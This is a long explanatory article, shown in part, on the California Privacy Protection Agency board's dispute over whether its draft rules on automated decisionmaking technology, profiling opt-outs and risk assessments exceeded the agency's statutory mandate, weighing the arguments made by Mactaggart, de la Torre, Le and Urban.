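# The California Privacy Protection Agency board's dispute over its authority to regulate artificial intelligence

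## What the statute told the agency to do, and what the draft rules said

California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) in November 2020 by passing Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA). The measure amended the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which gives residents rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them. It also instructed the new agency to write detailed rules, including some on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which is roughly software that makes decisions about people or helps someone else make them. From late 2023 to July 2025, the agency's board members disagreed over how much authority that instruction gave the agency. Two argued that the draft rules went beyond privacy into the general regulation of artificial intelligence. The others defended the drafts or wanted to hear from the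 public before cutting them back.

### The agency and its board

The agency, which now also uses the name CalPrivacy, enforces the CCPA and a separate law on data brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *Laws and regulations*. The section of law that created it, reprinted in Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020), puts a five-member board in charge. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one member each. Members must have relevant skills, particularly in privacy and technology, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Handbook*.

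Three people in the dispute had sat on the board since it was formed in March 2021. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Board Members Appointed to California Privacy Protection Agency* (2021) gives their backgrounds at the time. Jennifer Urban, the chair, taught law at the University of California, Berkeley, and directed its technology policy clinic. Vinhcent Le was an attorney at the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit, where his work included preventing algorithmic bias in economic opportunity. Lydia de la Torre taught law at Santa Clara University.

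Attorney General Rob Bonta appointed Alastair Mactaggart, a Bay Area real estate developer, to the board in October 2022, filling the seat that Angela Sierra had held, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mactaggart Joins California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2022). Mactaggart had spent more than $9 million on the ballot initiatives behind the state's privacy law, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘I’m Not in Tech’s Pocket’* (2023). His group, Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022), describes itself as the creator of both the CCPA and Proposition 24. Mactaggart spoke as Proposition 24's chief sponsor when he told his colleagues what it was for, but a sponsor's recollection does not bind a court.

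Jeffrey Worthe held the remaining seat, which Chris Thompson, a founding member, had left in December 2022 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2022). Philip Laird, the general counsel, advised the board on what the statute allowed. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024) lists him with all five members at the meeting of March 8, 2024. Before the dispute was over, Speaker Robert Rivas appointed Brandie Nonnecke, the founding director of a technology policy lab, to the board (CITRIS, *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*).

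### The two delegations

A California agency can make binding rules only on subjects that a statute assigns to it. The provision that assigns a subject is called a delegation, and it both grants and limits the agency's power. Section 1798.185 of the Civil Code contains a long list of delegations to the CPPA, and the board's argument was about two of them. Both appear in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3286* (2024), which amended the section.

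The risk-assessment delegation covers businesses whose handling of personal information "presents significant risk to consumers' privacy or security". The agency must require them to carry out a cybersecurity audit every year and to submit regular risk assessments. In a written risk assessment, the business weighs the benefits of using the information (to itself, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public) against the risks to the consumer's rights. The statute says this is done with "the goal of restricting or prohibiting the processing" where the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits.

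The ADMT delegation is shorter. It requires the agency to issue regulations "governing access and opt-out rights" for businesses' use of automated decisionmaking technology, "including profiling". A business's response to an access request must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for the person. The opt-out right would let people tell a business not to use the technology on their information.

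A reference to "(a)(15)" in the record can mean either the risk-assessment delegation or the ADMT delegation, depending on its date. Speakers in 2024 cited the first as subdivision (a)(15) and the second as (a)(16), and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) used the same numbers. Assembly Bill 3286, which the governor signed in July 2024, renumbered the two provisions (a)(14) and (a)(15).

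Neither delegation mentions artificial intelligence, and National Law Review notes that the statute does not define ADMT. Whoever defined the term would therefore decide how many business practices the opt-out right covered.

The statute defines profiling as automated processing of personal information to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, and in particular to analyze or predict such things as the person's work performance, finances, health, interests, behavior or movements. It expressly lets the agency define profiling further by regulation. In its March 2024 draft, the agency used that authority to add intelligence, ability, aptitude, predispositions and mental health. The change was modest, because all but mental health already appear in the statute's list of inferences that count as personal information.

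Section 1798.185 also contains broader language. Its list of delegations opens with "including, but not limited to", and a later subdivision permits additional regulations "as necessary to further the purposes of this title". Another section directs the agency to protect people's "fundamental privacy rights" in the use of their information while considering the impact on businesses. A large part of the dispute was over how much these general clauses add to the specific ones.

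### The test for a regulation

To be valid, a California regulation must fall within the authority that the legislature or the voters gave the agency, be consistent with the statute and be reasonably necessary to carry out the statute's purpose. A rule outside that authority is invalid even if it is sensible policy. One commenter raised these limits in a February 2025 letter, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) published among the comments on its rules. The letter quotes section 11342.2 of the Government Code, under which a regulation has no effect "unless consistent and not in conflict with the statute", and cites a 1976 decision, *Credit Insurance General Agents Association v. Payne*.

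The Office of Administrative Law, a state office, applies the test first, reviewing each new regulation for authority, consistency, necessity and clarity before it takes effect. It approved the final version of the CPPA's rules in September 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *California Finalizes Updates to Existing CCPA Regulations*. If someone sues after the office approves a regulation, a court can still find that an agency exceeded its powers.

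All of this applies to finished regulations, but the text before the board in March 2024 was still an early draft. Every page carried a notice that the agency had not yet started formal rulemaking, the public notice and comment process that a California agency uses to adopt binding rules. The members were arguing about the agency's authority well before anyone outside the agency had to rule on it.

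### The March 2024 draft: what counted as ADMT

Agency staff prepared a 17-page draft on automated decisionmaking technology for the board in December 2023. They released a heavily revised text on February 23, 2024, as Technology Law's *California Releases Updated Draft CPRA Regs Governing Artificial Intelligence* reported. The new document, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), is 35 pages long.

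The draft rules defined ADMT as any technology that used computation to process personal information and that carried out a decision, replaced a human decisionmaker or served to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Ordinary statistics qualified, as did machine learning and artificial intelligence. To "substantially facilitate" a decision meant that a human used the output as "a key factor", so a manager who chose among job applicants mainly by a compatibility score would be using ADMT. The definition also included profiling, even when no decision followed from it.

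Staff excluded everyday tools such as firewalls, spam filters, spellcheckers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets from the definition of ADMT, provided the tool did not itself execute, replace or substantially facilitate a decision. In an example staff gave, a business that used spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to fire was using ADMT. The final rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), are much narrower on this point and cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking.

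### The uses that triggered duties

The draft rules imposed duties on a business only when it used automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for a significant decision, for extensive profiling, or for certain kinds of training.

A significant decision was one that gave or denied a person something in any of these fields: lending and other financial services, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, healthcare, or essential goods such as groceries and fuel. Employment included hiring, firing, promotion, pay, bonuses and the assignment of work, so the rule covered a rideshare company that set drivers' fares by algorithm. It did not cover decisions based on information that the CCPA exempts.

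"Extensive profiling" covered three broad categories. The first was systematic observation of employees, contractors, students and applicants. The second was systematic observation of places open to the public, as when a grocery chain tracks shoppers' phones over wi-fi to study how they move through its stores. The third was profiling for behavioral advertising, which the draft defined more broadly than the CCPA defines "cross-context behavioral advertising". The statutory term covers targeting based on a person's activity across different businesses and websites. The California Privacy Protection Agency's drafters added targeting based on activity within one company's own sites and apps. An online shop that recommended products based on a customer's past purchases there would have had to offer an opt-out, although the information never left the shop and no significant decision was involved.

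The draft rules also covered businesses that used personal information to train ADMT that was "capable of being used" to make significant decisions, establish someone's identity, identify or profile people by their bodies or voices, or generate deepfakes. This applied even if the developer did not intend the technology for any of those uses.

### Notice, opt-out, access and the exceptions

Before using ADMT in any of these ways, a business had to give people a notice explaining their rights and its specific purpose for using the technology ("to improve our services" was too vague). Unless it used the technology only for training, it also had to explain the system's logic, the main parameters behind the output, and any human's role.

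The draft rules required a business to offer at least two ways to opt out, and a cookie banner alone did not suffice. If a person opted out after processing had begun, the business had to stop within 15 business days, could not use or keep the information the system had already processed, and had to pass the instruction on to its service providers. It then had to wait a year before asking the person to reconsider.

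Someone who asked for access was entitled to learn what the system had produced about them, how the business had used that output and how the system's logic had applied in their case. The business had 45 days to answer. If automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) had contributed to certain adverse decisions, such as a dismissal or a loan refusal, the business had to tell the person about the right of access without being asked.

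Several exceptions let a business refuse an opt-out, and they varied with the use.

| Use of ADMT | When a business could refuse an opt-out | Right of access |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decision | Necessary for security, fraud prevention or safety; human appeal; or, for admission, hiring, work assignment and pay only, an evaluated tool | Yes |
| Profiling at work or in education | Necessary for security, fraud prevention or safety; or an evaluated tool that only assesses ability or performance | Yes |
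| Profiling in public places | Necessary for security, fraud prevention or safety | Yes |
| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Never | Yes |
| Training | Never | No |

The human appeal exception was the broadest of these. A business could omit the opt-out for any significant decision if it let the person appeal to a qualified reviewer with authority to overturn the result. An "evaluated tool" was one that the business had checked to ensure it worked as intended and did not discriminate against protected groups, and for which it had policies and training serving the same purpose. A company could therefore refuse an opt-out from software that screened job applicants if it had tested the software, but it could never refuse one from targeted advertising.

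Besides its rules on access and opting out, this part of the draft required businesses to evaluate some technology for accuracy and discrimination. The requirement covered technology that used faces, voices or gestures to identify or profile people, when a business used it for a significant decision or for extensive profiling. It applied whether or not anyone objected to the technology's use.

### Where the draft named artificial intelligence

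The agency defined artificial intelligence separately, as a machine-based system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". Its examples included large language models and facial recognition. Unlike the definition of ADMT, this one did not mention personal information or human decisions.

The term "artificial intelligence" mattered almost only in the rules on risk assessments. The article on notice, opt-out and access did not use it separately, and covered artificial intelligence only as one of the techniques that ADMT might employ. The risk-assessment article required a business to do an assessment before it used personal information to train either ADMT or artificial intelligence with any of the capabilities in the opt-out list, including deepfakes. It also covered training for the operation of generative models, such as large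 language models, which the opt-out list did not include. A company that trained a chatbot on personal information would have had to assess the risks, but people would not have had a right to opt out just because the chatbot was a language model.

Two further provisions mentioned artificial intelligence. A business had to record what it did to maintain the quality of the personal information that its AI system processed. A developer that supplied its AI system to other businesses for uses requiring an assessment had to give them the facts they needed for their own assessments. The developer's duty and the training trigger both applied only to systems trained on personal information, and any defense of these provisions as privacy rules had to start with that limit.

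Besides training, the draft rules required a risk assessment for selling or sharing personal information, for most processing of sensitive information, and for using ADMT for significant decisions or extensive profiling. The business had to complete the assessment before starting the activity and review it at least every three years. The harms it might consider included discrimination, higher prices, lower pay and psychological distress, a broader list than the word "privacy" suggests to most people. The draft barred the business from going ahead if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits, turning what the statute describes as a goal of the assessments into a rule.

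The board voted 3–2 on March 8, 2024 to move this text toward formal rulemaking, according to Inside Privacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Takes Next Step on New Automated Decision Making*. It voted 4–1 in November 2024 to begin formal rulemaking and 5–0 in July 2025 to adopt a narrower version of the text.

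## The case that the drafts exceeded the agency's mandate

Alastair Mactaggart and Lydia de la Torre made most of their case at two public meetings, on December 8, 2023 and March 8, 2024. They and the business groups that agreed with them mixed three complaints: that the drafts were too broad, covering conduct nobody worries about; that they were too costly; and that the agency had no authority to adopt them. An unauthorized rule is invalid whatever its merits, but a court will usually leave breadth and cost to the agency unless the rule goes further than the statute's purpose could reasonably require.

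### "Basically software"

Mactaggart first objected to the definition of automated decisionmaking technology. The December 2023 draft covered any system that used computation to make a decision or to "facilitate human decision making", which Mactaggart calls "basically software" in the agency's transcript of the meeting. He said a company that bought an accounting program to remind it when to pay its bills would have to explain why it had not bought a different program, and whether it had tested this one for fairness. Neelofer Shaikh, an agency attorney, answered that the duties applied only to the uses listed in the draft, which did not include bill reminders.

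Some of the listed uses were also broad. One was profiling people in public places, which Mactaggart read as covering anyone who searched Yelp for a Chinese restaurant while walking down the street. Shaikh said staff had meant technologies such as facial recognition and license plate readers, and the March 2024 draft covered only systematic observation.

The March draft also narrowed the definition of ADMT by adding the "key factor" test, but Mactaggart thought the draft was materially the same. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript of the March meeting, he argues that the definition would apply every time a human looked at software output, and so to "all software". Jennifer Urban, the chair, reminded him that the decision also had to be significant. He listed the fields that the draft covered and replied: "You're talking about the economy." (The transcript also puts Mactaggart's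 name on a defense of the draft's exceptions that is evidently Vinhcent Le's.)

"All software" was an exaggeration. The technology had to process personal information, and Shaikh told the board that a "key factor" was one that played a very meaningful role. But de la Torre showed that the line was hard to find. She graded her students with a spreadsheet formula that weighted the grade 70% and participation 30%, and the result decided who got an A. She wondered whether the formula was ADMT, like the one for firing employees in the draft's example. Urban thought that de la Torre had set the standard herself and the spreadsheet only did the math. Le thought the draft's example was aimed at businesses that build a whole decision system inside Excel. De la Torre agreed that this was the aim and asked staff to make the example clearer.

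### Significant risk, and risk to what

Mactaggart's argument about authority began with the agency's power to require risk assessments, which is limited to "significant risk" to privacy or security. The draft treated every use of ADMT for a significant decision as such a risk. He said that, given the definition of ADMT, the agency would require an assessment from practically every business the law covers. If he was right, the "significant risk" limit would exclude almost no business, and courts try to avoid readings that leave a statute's words without effect.

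The burden of the assessments was a separate issue from the agency's mandate. In December, general counsel Philip Laird gave the board a very preliminary estimate that 20,000 to 30,000 California businesses met the law's revenue threshold of $25 million. Companies based elsewhere that do business in the state would add to that number. De la Torre, who had prepared similar assessments under other laws, said they could run to 40 or even 80 pages, and that the draft required as much of small organizations as of large ones.

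Mactaggart also thought the assessments covered the wrong subjects. The December draft had businesses consider discrimination and harms to political participation and religious activity, among others. He did not think a privacy regulator should make companies address them. In March he granted that a more just and equitable society was a good goal, but said the statute was about privacy. People could already ask to see the information a business held about them, and correct it if it was wrong. He suggested that automated processing might even preserve privacy better than the alternative.

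He gave an example of how fairness and privacy can conflict. The December draft required a business to explain certain refusals to the people it had refused. An employer with 10,000 resumes and one vacancy might then have to keep information on 9,999 rejected applicants in case they asked why. The rule was meant to make hiring more transparent, but it would lead companies to keep more personal data.

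The workplace rules bothered him most. He saw no reason why a call center worker who took two calls an hour, when the average was 27, should be able to opt out of the software that counted the calls. "We're a privacy agency," he said, not an HR agency. He did think employees should know about the monitoring, and he thought profiling went too far if, for example, an employer looked for workers with medical problems so that it could lay them off, or tracked union organizers after hours.

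This line is reasonable as policy, but it is not in the statute. The profiling covered by the ADMT delegation expressly includes predictions about performance at work. Mactaggart also did not always favor the narrower reading. In December he wanted the draft to keep the opt-outs for behavioral advertising and for training, at least to get public comment on them. Both are further from the words "automated decisionmaking" than a call center's performance software is. He seems to have been guided mainly by the view that privacy law exists to stop companies from tracking people in ways they don't expect.

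By November 2024 Mactaggart was calling the proposal so broad that it was unworkable, according to Metaverse Law. In March he had gone further, saying that the board was "straying from what the text says".

### A loan officer reads a score

Mactaggart's clearest example was a loan application. He said people worry that an algorithm will turn them down without anyone looking at their case, but the draft would also apply when a loan officer spent a long time on the application and also read a software score. He told the board that Colorado did "the exact opposite", and that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was narrower still.

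If the score is a key factor in the officer's decision and no exemption applies, the March 2024 draft treats the lender as using ADMT for a significant decision, even if the officer considers the application carefully. The lender must assess the risks, notify the applicant beforehand and explain on request how it used the score. It must also let the applicant opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can reverse the decision.

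Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An officer who really weighs the application takes the decision outside that article, but one who simply follows the score may not. The EU's Court of Justice decided a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA on December 7, 2023, the day before the board met. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, which is not very far from using it as a key factor.

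In Colorado, the lender may refuse the opt-out if the officer has authority to change the result and meaningfully considers the data or the score, rather than simply approving the result. Le pointed out that the lender must still give the applicant information about the process.

| Law | Can the applicant opt out of the score? | Must the lender assess the risks? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 draft | Yes, unless the lender offers a human appeal | Yes |
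| GDPR | No, if the officer really weighs the application | Yes, if the profiling is systematic and extensive |
| Colorado | The lender may refuse, if the officer really weighs the application | Yes, if the profiling poses a foreseeable risk of certain harms |

Le thought California's human appeal exception had much the same effect as Colorado's approach. Le acknowledged, though, that Colorado accepts a human's involvement in the original decision, while the draft's exception required a person to be available to reconsider it afterwards. Mactaggart preferred Colorado's version because it was simpler. Under it, a business whose staff made the decisions would not have to set up an appeals process to avoid offering an opt-out.

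Shaikh, replying for the staff, made two points. First, Colorado's statute has no separate clause on automated decisionmaking technology and provides an opt-out only from profiling that furthers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, while California's delegation has no such limitation. Second, the assessment requirement in Colorado's rules covers solely automated, human-reviewed and human-involved processing alike.

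De la Torre objected that the Colorado statute requires an assessment only where profiling threatens particular harms. The rule Shaikh read aloud included that condition, listing harms such as unfair or deceptive treatment, unlawful disparate impact, and financial or physical injury. Colorado therefore requires assessments in fewer cases than the draft, which required one for every significant decision made with ADMT. The difference may not matter much in the loan example, since a faulty score could easily cause financial injury. Mactaggart answered that his point about Colorado mainly concerned the opt-out, where his argument was stronger.

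Mactaggart argued that the wording of the ADMT delegation came straight from the GDPR. Other jurisdictions' laws do not by themselves limit the CPPA's authority, but they would matter if California's voters had borrowed their language and the limits that came with it. Both the GDPR and the California measure use the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". However, the California measure omits the GDPR's word "solely" and its requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect. A court could easily take those omissions as deliberate, in which case the comparison would weaken his argument.

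The CCPA's exemptions also weaken the loan example. When Mactaggart said that a credit report would count as ADMT, Shaikh answered that the CCPA exempts information subject to the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. The CCPA also exempts information subject to the main federal law on financial privacy, so the draft would not have covered much of what a bank knows about a loan applicant. Mactaggart's argument works better for a manager who reads a score before hiring someone. Colorado's privacy law is not a useful model for that case because, unlike California's, it does not protect employees or job applicants.

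### De la Torre: succeed first, then ask for more

De la Torre shared many of the drafts' aims, including letting people opt out of intrusive surveillance at work and giving them a right to human intervention in important decisions. But in December she said the agency should stay within its mandate, and that other state agencies were already working on fairness and discrimination in employment. Mactaggart wanted to cut the questions about fairness from risk assessments, but she thought assessments were a better tool for fairness than individual opt-outs, since giving individuals rights would not necessarily make a system fair.

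She proposed a narrower right with a plain name, the right to opt out of "intrusive profiling", and fewer exceptions. She thought consumers would understand it, and that some companies would drop a practice rather than describe it to customers in those words. Shaikh pointed out that the statute does not define "intrusive", so the agency would still have to decide which profiling qualified.

In March, de la Torre objected to letting people opt out of having their data used for training. She distinguished "thinking with data", such as training a model, from "acting with data", such as using the model to reject an applicant. If enough people withheld their data from training, she said, the resulting systems might be biased. Le accepted that this could happen if millions of people opted out, especially if they came mostly from one demographic group, but noted that generative models had leaked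 text from their training data. Training can therefore harm privacy before anyone acts on the model's output. De la Torre's distinction has some support in the statute, though she did not rely on it, because the delegation concerns businesses' "use" of ADMT, and training a system is arguably a step before using it.

De la Torre also worried that the draft conflicted with Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order on AI, a concern she took from a comment sent to the agency. She said she had not read the order. Laird saw no inconsistency, and Le, who had worked with the governor's office to carry out the order, explained that it mostly concerned how state agencies use generative AI. Although staff had briefed the governor's office on the new draft and received no comments, de la Torre still wanted the office's views before the board went ahead. Seeking them may have been politically prudent, but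 an executive order cannot reduce a power that voters granted by statute.

She made her main argument just before the vote. She said that she had worked on privacy for over ten years and was about to vote against something she had spent three years on. She argued that the agency's delegation was limited and that it could not solve every problem workers and artists had described to the board that afternoon. If the agency overreached and lost in court, it could lose "not only the rules, but potentially the delegation". She said it would do better to enact rules that were clearly within its scope, and then use that success to ask the legislature for more power.

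De la Torre did not explain how the agency could lose the delegation itself. A court that strikes down a regulation leaves the statute in place, and Proposition 24 allows the legislature to amend the statute only in ways that further its purpose. A more likely danger is that a court would read the delegation narrowly and bind the agency to that reading in every later rulemaking. Delay also carried a legal risk. According to Metaverse Law, the agency said at the November 2024 meeting that someone had sued it for failing to issue rules on ADMT opt-outs. De la Torre had left the board by then, as the agenda in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *October 4, 2024 Board Meeting* (2024) lists her as a former member.

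### Whether the drafter's view should count for more

De la Torre told her colleagues that Mactaggart's opinion on scope had a different weight from theirs because "he literally wrote the law". She said she would find it very hard to support any finding on scope that he did not share. Mactaggart answered, "I don't think I'm that special." Le added that all their votes were equal.

California courts would side with Mactaggart on this. They interpret a ballot measure much like any other statute, starting with its words. If the words are ambiguous, the courts turn to evidence of what voters understood, chiefly the official pamphlet that the state sends to every voter. In *Robert L. v. Superior Court* (2003), the California Supreme Court explained that the opinions of an initiative's drafters are not relevant, because nobody can be sure that the voters knew of them. Mactaggart's memory of Proposition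 24's purpose would count only to the extent that the measure or the pamphlet stated the same purpose. Courts would give his arguments from the text the same weight as anyone else's.

De la Torre also had a more practical reason. She expected someone to sue over the rules and thought Mactaggart's group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, might become a party to the case. The agency would find it awkward to defend its reading of the law against the law's best-known sponsor, and a 5–0 vote would at least avoid that. This is sensible advice about litigation, but Mactaggart's vote would not affect whether the rules were lawful.

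### The business groups' legal case

De la Torre also pointed out that the agency kept hearing the same objection from outside, that its rules were out of scope. Some of that consistency probably came from coordination. In December 2023 a speaker for the Bay Area Council, which represents large employers, said that the draft's detailed requirements "go far beyond the mandate of the CPRA", and in March a speaker for the California Asian Chamber of Commerce said so in nearly identical words. At the November 2024 meeting, much of the criticism was about breadth and cost. Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024) reports that commenters complained the definition of ADMT could require burdensome assessments for any technology involving computation, and that business groups warned companies might leave the state.

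The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) made the most detailed argument about authority at the March meeting. Its speaker, Ronak Daylami, said that the draft was "veering into rewriting the law at times". Daylami argued, for example, that voters had contemplated only cross-context behavioral advertising, whereas the draft also covered a company's advertising to its own customers. When a statute names one practice and omits a related one, a court may infer that the agency cannot regulate the second. The agency could answer that its power came from the word "profiling" in the ADMT delegation, which extends to a person's interests and behavior. The business groups also disagreed on this point with Mactaggart, who was a "big, huge fan" of the advertising opt-out.

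CalChamber also criticized the training opt-out. Daylami said that developers look for patterns across a whole dataset and do not usually identify the people in it, so honoring an opt-out would mean processing more personal data. CalChamber also wanted businesses to submit risk assessments only if they were relevant to an investigation. That request had little legal basis, because the statute directs the agency to require regular submissions.

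The objection best supported by the statute's text was to the rules on testing. CalChamber complained that the agency had moved into "general regulations of ADMT as opposed to privacy regulations" by asking about fairness, validity and model logic. CalChamber is wrong about logic, because the statute requires businesses to give people meaningful information about it. But the March draft also included a separate duty to test some face and voice technology for accuracy and discrimination, which falls outside the "access and opt-out rights" covered by the ADMT delegation. To defend that duty, the agency would have to rely on the risk-assessment delegation or on its general power to further the statute's purposes.

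## The case that the drafts were within the mandate

Shortly before the public comments on March 8, 2024, Vinhcent Le said he thought the draft was within the scope of the statute. He wanted his opinion on the record in case a court ever read the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript. He added that many of the organizations that disagreed had "a vested interest" in doing so and were giving only one side of the story. Philip Laird, the general counsel, agreed with him. Neither man gave a legal reason at that point, and Le expected the formal statement of reasons, which staff had not yet written, to help the board judge whether the statute justified the rules.

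California courts decide for themselves whether a regulation falls within an agency's delegated power, so these endorsements would carry little weight in a lawsuit. The reasons behind them come from the rest of that meeting, the November 8, 2024 meeting, and the documents the agency prepared for formal rulemaking.

### "Including profiling"

The textual case starts from the ADMT delegation in the voters' measure, which covers technology "including profiling" without the GDPR's limits to "solely" automated decisions and to legal or similarly significant effects. Mactaggart told the board in November that those limits were nevertheless "the intention here", but Urban replied that, as she understood it, "solely" was explicitly removed from the California text (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session*, 2024). She also doubted that the word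 limited much in Europe, where nobody meant it to let a company escape the rule by pretending that a person was involved.

A court could well take the omission of "solely" as deliberate, and this is the defenders' best argument. But the delegation still concerns automated *decisionmaking*, so even without that word, a court could hold that a score is not a decision when a person reads it and then makes up their own mind.

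Urban relied on the statute's definition of profiling to defend one of the most contested parts of the draft, the opt-out from ads that a company shows its own customers. She said the statute requires opt-outs for profiling and defines the term broadly enough to cover many interactions between a business and its customers. The draft offered opt-outs only for "extensive" profiling, so on her reading the agency was using less power than it had. Jeffrey Worthe thought the rule sounded like "a pretty strange restriction" until Shaikh explained that it did not ban the ads. Customers could opt out of them, much as people unsubscribe from an email list.

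Business speakers replied that the compromise behind the CCPA had left companies free to advertise to their own customers, and Le said he was "responsive to that". The board could honor that compromise as a matter of policy, but the compromise would limit the agency's authority only if it were in the text that voters approved.

Urban also reminded the November meeting that the agency was "legally mandated" to write rules on opt-outs and risk assessments. Because of that mandate, the board could not follow several business groups' suggestion to leave the whole subject to the legislature. The mandate does not show that the agency had to write these particular rules, and Mactaggart thought a much narrower set would satisfy it.

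A California agency must explain the purpose and necessity of each proposed rule in a statement of reasons. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) cites the risk-assessment and ADMT delegations and, separately as a fallback, the subdivision that permits regulations to further the purposes of the CCPA. The agency's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) cites only one section as authority, section 1798.185, which contains all three provisions.

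The general clause matters most for the duty to test face and voice technology for accuracy and discrimination. The law lets people correct their personal information, so testing for accuracy is fairly easy to connect to it, but testing for discrimination is harder unless discrimination is a kind of privacy harm.

### Conditions within conditions

Urban answered the "all software" complaint by saying that her colleagues should stop reading the definition of ADMT by itself. She thought it "devilishly difficult" to define the relevant technologies, and said staff had dealt with this by combining the definition with other requirements. A business had to offer an opt-out only if the CCPA covered it, its technology met the definition, it used the technology for a listed purpose, and no exception applied.

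Mactaggart's examples from November show how much these conditions narrowed the rules. He said booking software at a restaurant or a barbershop would trigger a risk assessment, but most barbershops are too small for the CCPA to cover. A large restaurant chain may be covered, but a restaurant reservation is not obviously an "essential" service. He also cited software that tells a school applicant that a transcript is missing. Education was a listed field, but a reminder is hardly a key factor in the admission decision.

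His objection to the phrase "access to" was stronger. The draft's definition of a significant decision covered decisions that resulted in "access to" housing, lending and so on, as well as decisions that provided or denied them. In March he asked whether a person had access to a bank because they saw an ad for it, or because there was a branch on the corner. Le agreed that the phrase might be too broad, and Shaikh offered to fix it before or during formal rulemaking, but it was still in the draft in November. Le then said that he did not want risk assessments for a reservation on Booking.com, and conceded that the language "doesn't quite get us there".

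So the conditions refute the claim that the draft covered all software, but the defenders accepted that some of them were too loose. The conditions also help the defenders less on risk assessments, where the statute sets its own condition, a "significant risk" to privacy or security. Mactaggart pointed out that this delegation does not mention automated decisionmaking. He said that Ashkan Soltani, by then the agency's executive director, had been his consultant on the measure and had persuaded him to leave out specific technologies because technology changes. The defenders could answer that the draft did not regulate technology as such, since ADMT counted only when a business used it for a listed activity. But if two lenders made the same decisions from the same information and only one used a scoring program, the program could be the only reason that lender needed an assessment.

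### An easy way out

Le would have preferred a plain right to opt out of significant decisions. He defended the human appeal exception partly as a concession to businesses, and thought the exceptions together "swallow a lot of the opt-outs". He could not imagine a business choosing to accept opt-outs rather than offer appeals. Offering appeals would mean having a person review decisions, which he wanted to encourage, and he believed most businesses that made such decisions already had a process for it. In November he gave the example of a job applicant rejected by tracking software, who could write back to say that their education should count for three years of experience.

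Staff gave a similar practical reason for the exception covering evaluated tools. Kristen Anderson, another agency attorney, described an employer that screens thousands of resumes for a job starting the same day, or assigns work to hundreds of people almost instantly. Opt-outs might not be feasible at that scale.

Lydia de la Torre noted that on the staff's chart, human appeal was available in only two of the six situations with an opt-out. Mactaggart did not think appeals would work at scale. He imagined a customer telling Amazon to deliver a package without using its delivery software, and Amazon having to build a process just to refuse.

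The exception makes the draft easier to comply with, but it cannot give the agency authority it lacks. If the ADMT delegation does not reach a loan officer who reads a score, the agency cannot make the lender choose between an opt-out and an appeal. The delegation also calls for "opt-out rights", and this exception lets a business withhold one. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that it replaced a simple way to express a preference with a process in which people must plead their case to an employee of a business that probably does not want to grant their request. She objected on policy grounds, but a plaintiff could as easily make a legal argument that the agency had given people less than the voters ordered.

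### What counts as a privacy harm

Le said in March that he read the statute to mean that a company put his privacy at risk if it used his data to make an inaccurate or biased decision about him. When Mactaggart complained that the listed fields amounted to the whole economy, Le replied that Californians needed stronger rights in exactly those fields, given the state's racial wealth gap and the people who felt that these systems had kept them out. He added that financial institutions already did something close to a risk assessment under federal standards, and that the draft might cover financial technology companies that those standards did not.

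When Mactaggart asked how a company that bought software off the shelf was hurting anybody's privacy by using it, Urban replied that the statute is about personal information, which by itself has "no valence whatsoever". The risk of harm, she said, arises when somebody does something with it. She considered both men's positions reasonable and did not expect the board to settle what a privacy harm is.

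Staff expanded the list of harms that a business might consider in a risk assessment to include the disclosure of what people read and watch, which a federal law on video rentals already treats as a privacy matter. They also limited psychological and reputational harms to those that would affect an average consumer.

Under the risk-assessment delegation, a business must do an assessment if its processing presents a significant risk to "privacy or security", which favors Mactaggart. The assessment must then weigh the benefits against the risks to the consumer's *rights*, a broader term. Le therefore had a stronger case about what an assessment should contain than about which businesses had to do one.

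Inaccurate decisions and biased ones are separate problems, though Le did not distinguish them. Mactaggart had said that people were already protected because they could correct wrong information about themselves. But that right suggests that the statute treats wrong information as a privacy problem, and people mostly care about errors in their records because somebody may act on them. Bias is different because a system can discriminate using accurate information. Le would call that a privacy harm too, since the decision used personal information.

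Almost every decision a company makes about a person uses personal information, so without a limit, Le's view would turn much of employment, lending and consumer protection law into privacy law. Neither he nor Urban offered a limit in March. Urban explained why a privacy law has to regulate what companies do with information, but did not say which bad results count as harm to privacy.

### Training data and the governor's order

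Le had supported the opt-out from training but was "not wedded to it", and he wanted comments on whether it would really harm innovation. He cited the risk that a model would leak its training data, and he also thought there were reasons of dignity for not wanting one's information in a generative AI system. Removing one person would hardly change the dataset, he said, but it might mean a lot to that person. By November he said he was hearing a lot about healthcare, housing and employment, and less about training or behavioral advertising.

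These are reasons to want such a right, but they do not remove the limit that the word "use" places on the ADMT delegation. To connect training to use, the draft covered only technology "capable of" certain uses, but a technology can be capable of a use without being put to it.

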